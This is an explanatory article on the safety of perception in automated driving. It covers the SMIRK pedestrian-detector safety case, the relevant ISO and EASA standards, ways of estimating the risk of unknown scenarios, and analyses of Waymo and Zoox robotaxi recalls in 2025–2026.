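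Most of the misses within 50 m came from the anomaly detector, which rejected 2,762 correct detections as unfamiliar. The pedestrian detector missed only 165. Of the rejected detections, 2,546 were of the same simulated figure, a male road worker who did not appear in the training data. SMIRK missed him in 8 to 9 per cent of the images that showed him within 50 m, above the 7 per cent limit. The overall rate was still only 3.2 per cent because SMIRK rarely missed the other two figures in the test, a woman and a child. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the road worker.

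Once SMIRK has classed an object as an anomaly, it keeps doing so whatever the next images show, so a single rejection can affect a whole encounter. The team couldn't remove the anomaly detector, because without it SMIRK would produce false boxes in 0.21 per cent of images, twice the permitted rate.

Tests of the whole braking system looked better. The team varied six factors, including the pedestrian's appearance and the car's speed, which gave 2,430 possible combinations. They chose 25 scenarios that together cover every pairing of values from any two factors. SMIRK started braking in all 25, including the four with the road worker, and avoided a collision in 23. It also passed 25 more runs with slightly altered values. Even if all 50 runs had been independent random draws, they would only support a claim that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 6 per cent of encounters.

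### What the narrow ODD leaves out

Restricting the safety case to SMIRK's narrow operational design domain makes the evidence easier to collect, but adds the assumption that the car stays within that domain. An early version of the anomaly detector examined the whole image and showed promise in recognising nightfall or heavy fog. But it could not tell cones and boxes from pedestrians, so the team restricted it to the area around a detected object. If fog prevents the pedestrian detector from finding anything, the anomaly detector has nothing to examine.

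The simulator also limits what the tests can reveal. The 208,884 images in the independent test show only three human figures and two simple shapes. Animals, signposts and shadows appear only if someone adds them, so the tests provide little evidence about what else SMIRK might mistake for a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues argue that their evidence is sufficient for this ODD and also state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

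### What the standards require

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though no part is broken. Its term for the cause is "functional insufficiency", which can lie in the specification or in a component's performance. A detector that works as designed but misses a pedestrian in low sun has such an insufficiency. A broken camera falls under an older standard, ISO 26262.

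Developers who follow ISO 21448 first specify the system and analyse its risks. For each risk, they look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, and change the system if its expected response isn't acceptable. They then test the system in the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, adding any they find to the known list. If the remaining risk is too high, they modify the system and repeat the process.

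The 2022 edition is still the published one. Its revision began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. ISO has listed the revision as a working draft since 3 July 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both car standards to components that use AI. It covers training data, errors in the component's output and the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to choose and apply formal methods to show that a neural network is robust. For aircraft, EASA asks developers in its concept paper on machine learning to define the ODD of the learned component, show that the data represent it, and check that the trained model is stable and robust. The paper is guidance, but in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on draft specifications for trustworthy AI.

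None of these documents requires a formal proof for a perception network:

| Document | Edition | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, faults in car electronics and software | 2018 | recommended for conventional software units at the two strictest safety levels |
| ISO 21448, insufficiencies without a fault | 2022, revision in draft | allowed |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | 2024 | allowed |
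| ISO/IEC 24029-2, formal methods for neural networks | 2023 | the subject of the document, but optional |
| EASA's concept paper | second issue, 2024 | allowed as one means of showing stability and robustness |
| AMLAS | 2021 | allowed alongside or instead of tests |

Borg and colleagues used only tests, which they consider much more mature than formal verification for networks like SMIRK's. A developer who has a proof can add it as evidence for one claim, for example that small changes in brightness don't alter the output.

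### Scenarios that nobody has listed

One objection to ISO 21448's method is that developers can't tell from a list of known scenarios how many are missing. A detector that passes all 5,000 scenarios on a list may still fail in one that isn't on it. Adding another 1,000 would help with those 1,000, but the developers still wouldn't know how often a car meets a scenario that isn't on the list.

Under the standard, developers estimate before release how likely a vehicle is to meet an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour, and decide whether that residual risk is acceptable. They can estimate this likelihood without knowing what the unknown scenarios are. For example, if they classify 10,000 randomly chosen encounters and 12 kinds of scenario appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 12 in 10,000. This estimate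 includes harmless scenarios as well as hazardous ones, and it depends on someone noticing that a scenario is new.

Even a low residual risk can lead to frequent incidents in a large fleet. By the zero-failure formula, 3,000 random trips without a hazardous surprise support the claim that such surprises occur on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips. Waymo's cars make over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), so a rate just under that limit could mean about 500 surprises a week. To support a limit of one a week, the company would need about 1.5 million trips without a surprise, which is about three weeks of driving by the whole fleet.

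Developers therefore also need to monitor the system after release. A chapter of the ISO standard covers this operation phase, including what to observe and how to evaluate and resolve problems. In the United States, some of the findings become public through recalls, which companies file with NHTSA when they find a safety defect. A robotaxi company owns its cars, so it can carry out a recall by updating their software or restricting where they drive.

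### Keeping the cars away from floods and freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, slowed down at a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit but drove into the water. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), citing the NHTSA filing, reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps the same day, and began a recall four days later. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. According to the recall, as quoted by the Los Angeles Times, the defect is software that may let a car "slow and then drive into standing water on higher speed roadways".

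The new limits narrowed the ODD but did not repair the software. They took effect within a day, while the permanent remedy was still in development in May. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that Waymo reduced its operations during intense rain and limited access to areas where flash floods might occur, and that its San Antonio service was still suspended at that time.

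Waymo's rain limits resemble the contract-based search for safe landing conditions, which also removes conditions until the remaining ones are acceptable. But that search uses a calculation to show when it has removed enough, while Waymo had to set its limits after one reported event. Rain is also only a rough substitute for flooding, since many wet roads are safe and water can stay on a road long after the rain stops. Reports on Waymo's later recalls mention no second flooded-road incident, but this is weak evidence that the software improved, because cars kept away from heavy rain will meet few flooded roads.

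After Waymo lifted such a restriction on freeway driving, its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered construction zones, starting in early April 2026. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) counts at least 13 incidents in the recall filing, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the company resumed freeway service in the summer after working on the problem.

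The cars then entered closed freeway lanes again. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed another recall, which AutoSpies says covers 4,488 vehicles. According to Waymo, no collisions or injuries resulted. The company was still working on a remedy.

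These counts show that the first remedy left part of the failure region in place, and that the company's checks before it resumed service did not reveal this. They don't show whether the remedy reduced the problem, because that would require the number of closed lanes the cars encountered before and after the change, or at least the number of freeway miles they drove.

### One smoke incident in a fleet of 105 cars

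Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its fleet after a single event. On 20 June 2026, one of its cars came upon heavy smoke from a fire in a lane not yet closed off with cones. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed, guided by a remote operator, and the emergency services placed cones across two of the three lanes. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* takes this account from the company's recall report.

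The recall covers 105 vehicles. Zoox says its software update improves an existing ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke, and by July it had updated every car, according to Ubergizmo's *Amazon’s Zoox Recalls Entire Robotaxi Fleet to Fix Smoke Detection Flaw* (2026). Unlike Waymo, Zoox did not announce a limit on where or when its cars drive.

Zoox describes this as its only problem of this kind, and the reports mention no recurrence. Zoox has so few cars, however, that a lack of further incidents is only weak evidence that the update works. Suppose the old software would have caused an average of one such incident in the time Zoox had been operating. Even without the update, there would be a 37 per cent chance of no incident in an equally long period afterwards. Staged tests with artificial smoke could provide better evidence much sooner, if the smoke affects the sensors as a real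 fire would.

In a letter to robotaxi companies that July, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, called the inability to detect and respond properly to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency," a term from ISO 21448. He rejected the idea that such scenes are rare edge cases. If he is right, they belong among a company's known scenarios rather than in the unknown remainder.

### Whether the school-bus remedy worked

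All American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In 2025, several Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. The dates matter for judging the remedy:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Start of the period in which Atlanta's school district counts six violations |
| 20 August | Release of the first software version covered by the later recall |
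| September | An Atlanta television station broadcasts a video of one case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 November | Release of the first version no longer covered |
| 11 November | Latest of the six Atlanta cases |
| 17 November | Waymo completes its software update |
| December | Waymo files the recall |
| January 2026 | Another violation, which the National Transportation Safety Board later investigates |
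| November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the remedy worked |

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) gives the dates for Atlanta, and *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* gives the software versions. If the first Atlanta case happened in May, it predates the oldest recalled version by about three months. Either an earlier version had the same fault, or something else caused that case.

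The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. By then, Austin's school district had counted 20 violations since the start of the school year. It issued the twentieth citation after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district also asked Waymo to restrict the ODD by time of day, by not operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. or from 3 to 7 p.m. This would have kept the cars away from most school buses, whatever the cause of the violations, but it would also have removed more than eight hours of service a day. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had agreed. The company's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the November update had already made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

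NHTSA opened its November 2026 query, which covers 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported violations happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. This may reflect a real improvement, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it, and most schools were on holiday for several of those months. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car drove on, before and after the update.

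The first warnings about this fault came from outside the company. NHTSA opened its original investigation because of a media report, and the school districts counted the violations. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the agency concluded that earlier similar incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week. A company can overlook this kind of failure if its monitoring concentrates on collisions and hard braking, since an illegal pass often involves neither.

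### Perception, prediction or planning

An engineer who wants to learn about perception from these recalls has to know which part of the system was at fault. Perception identifies what is there, prediction estimates how it will move, and planning decides what the car should do. Recall reports mostly describe the car's behaviour, so the answer is often uncertain:

| Recall | What the car did | Likely fault |
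|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | Yielded to the bus, then decided it was in the way and drove on | planning |
| Flooded road | Recognised the hazard and slowed, then drove into the water | planning, or a wrong estimate of the depth |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | Did not recognise signs closing the ramps | probably perception |
| Smoke | Entered the scene, braked and tried to steer away | not stated |
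| Police officer's signals | Stopped for the officer, lost sight of the officer and drove on | perception, planning or both |

The evidence about cause is clearest for the original school-bus violations. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses, and according to its recall document, a car already yielding could decide that it "should proceed in order to cease impeding the other vehicle". The cause of the violations after the update is still unknown, and NHTSA's query is partly meant to find it.

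For the flooded road, NHTSA's letter says the software recognised the hazard, according to IBTimes UK. This suggests a planning failure, but the car may have detected water without being able to tell its depth. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the cars on the freeways "did not recognise" the closure signs. They may have failed to detect the signs, or detected but misinterpreted them. Geo News also mentions an earlier recall in which prediction was clearly at fault, because Waymo's software could misjudge how a towed vehicle would move.

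Zoox's description of its update covers both detection and response, so it doesn't show which failed. Heavy smoke, like the fog and dust in the Tesla investigation, can block a camera's view, but the car's attempt to steer away suggests that it had detected something.

Waymo's recall over police signals, filed on the same day as the second freeway recall, followed a collision on 8 May 2026. An officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle, according to AutoSpies. Waymo completed an update for this fault on 6 November.

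A test on single images could not have revealed this failure, because a detector that reported no officer while the officer was hidden was giving the correct output. The specification would have to cover the whole sequence and require the system to keep the signal in memory until the officer changes it or the car has another good reason to move.
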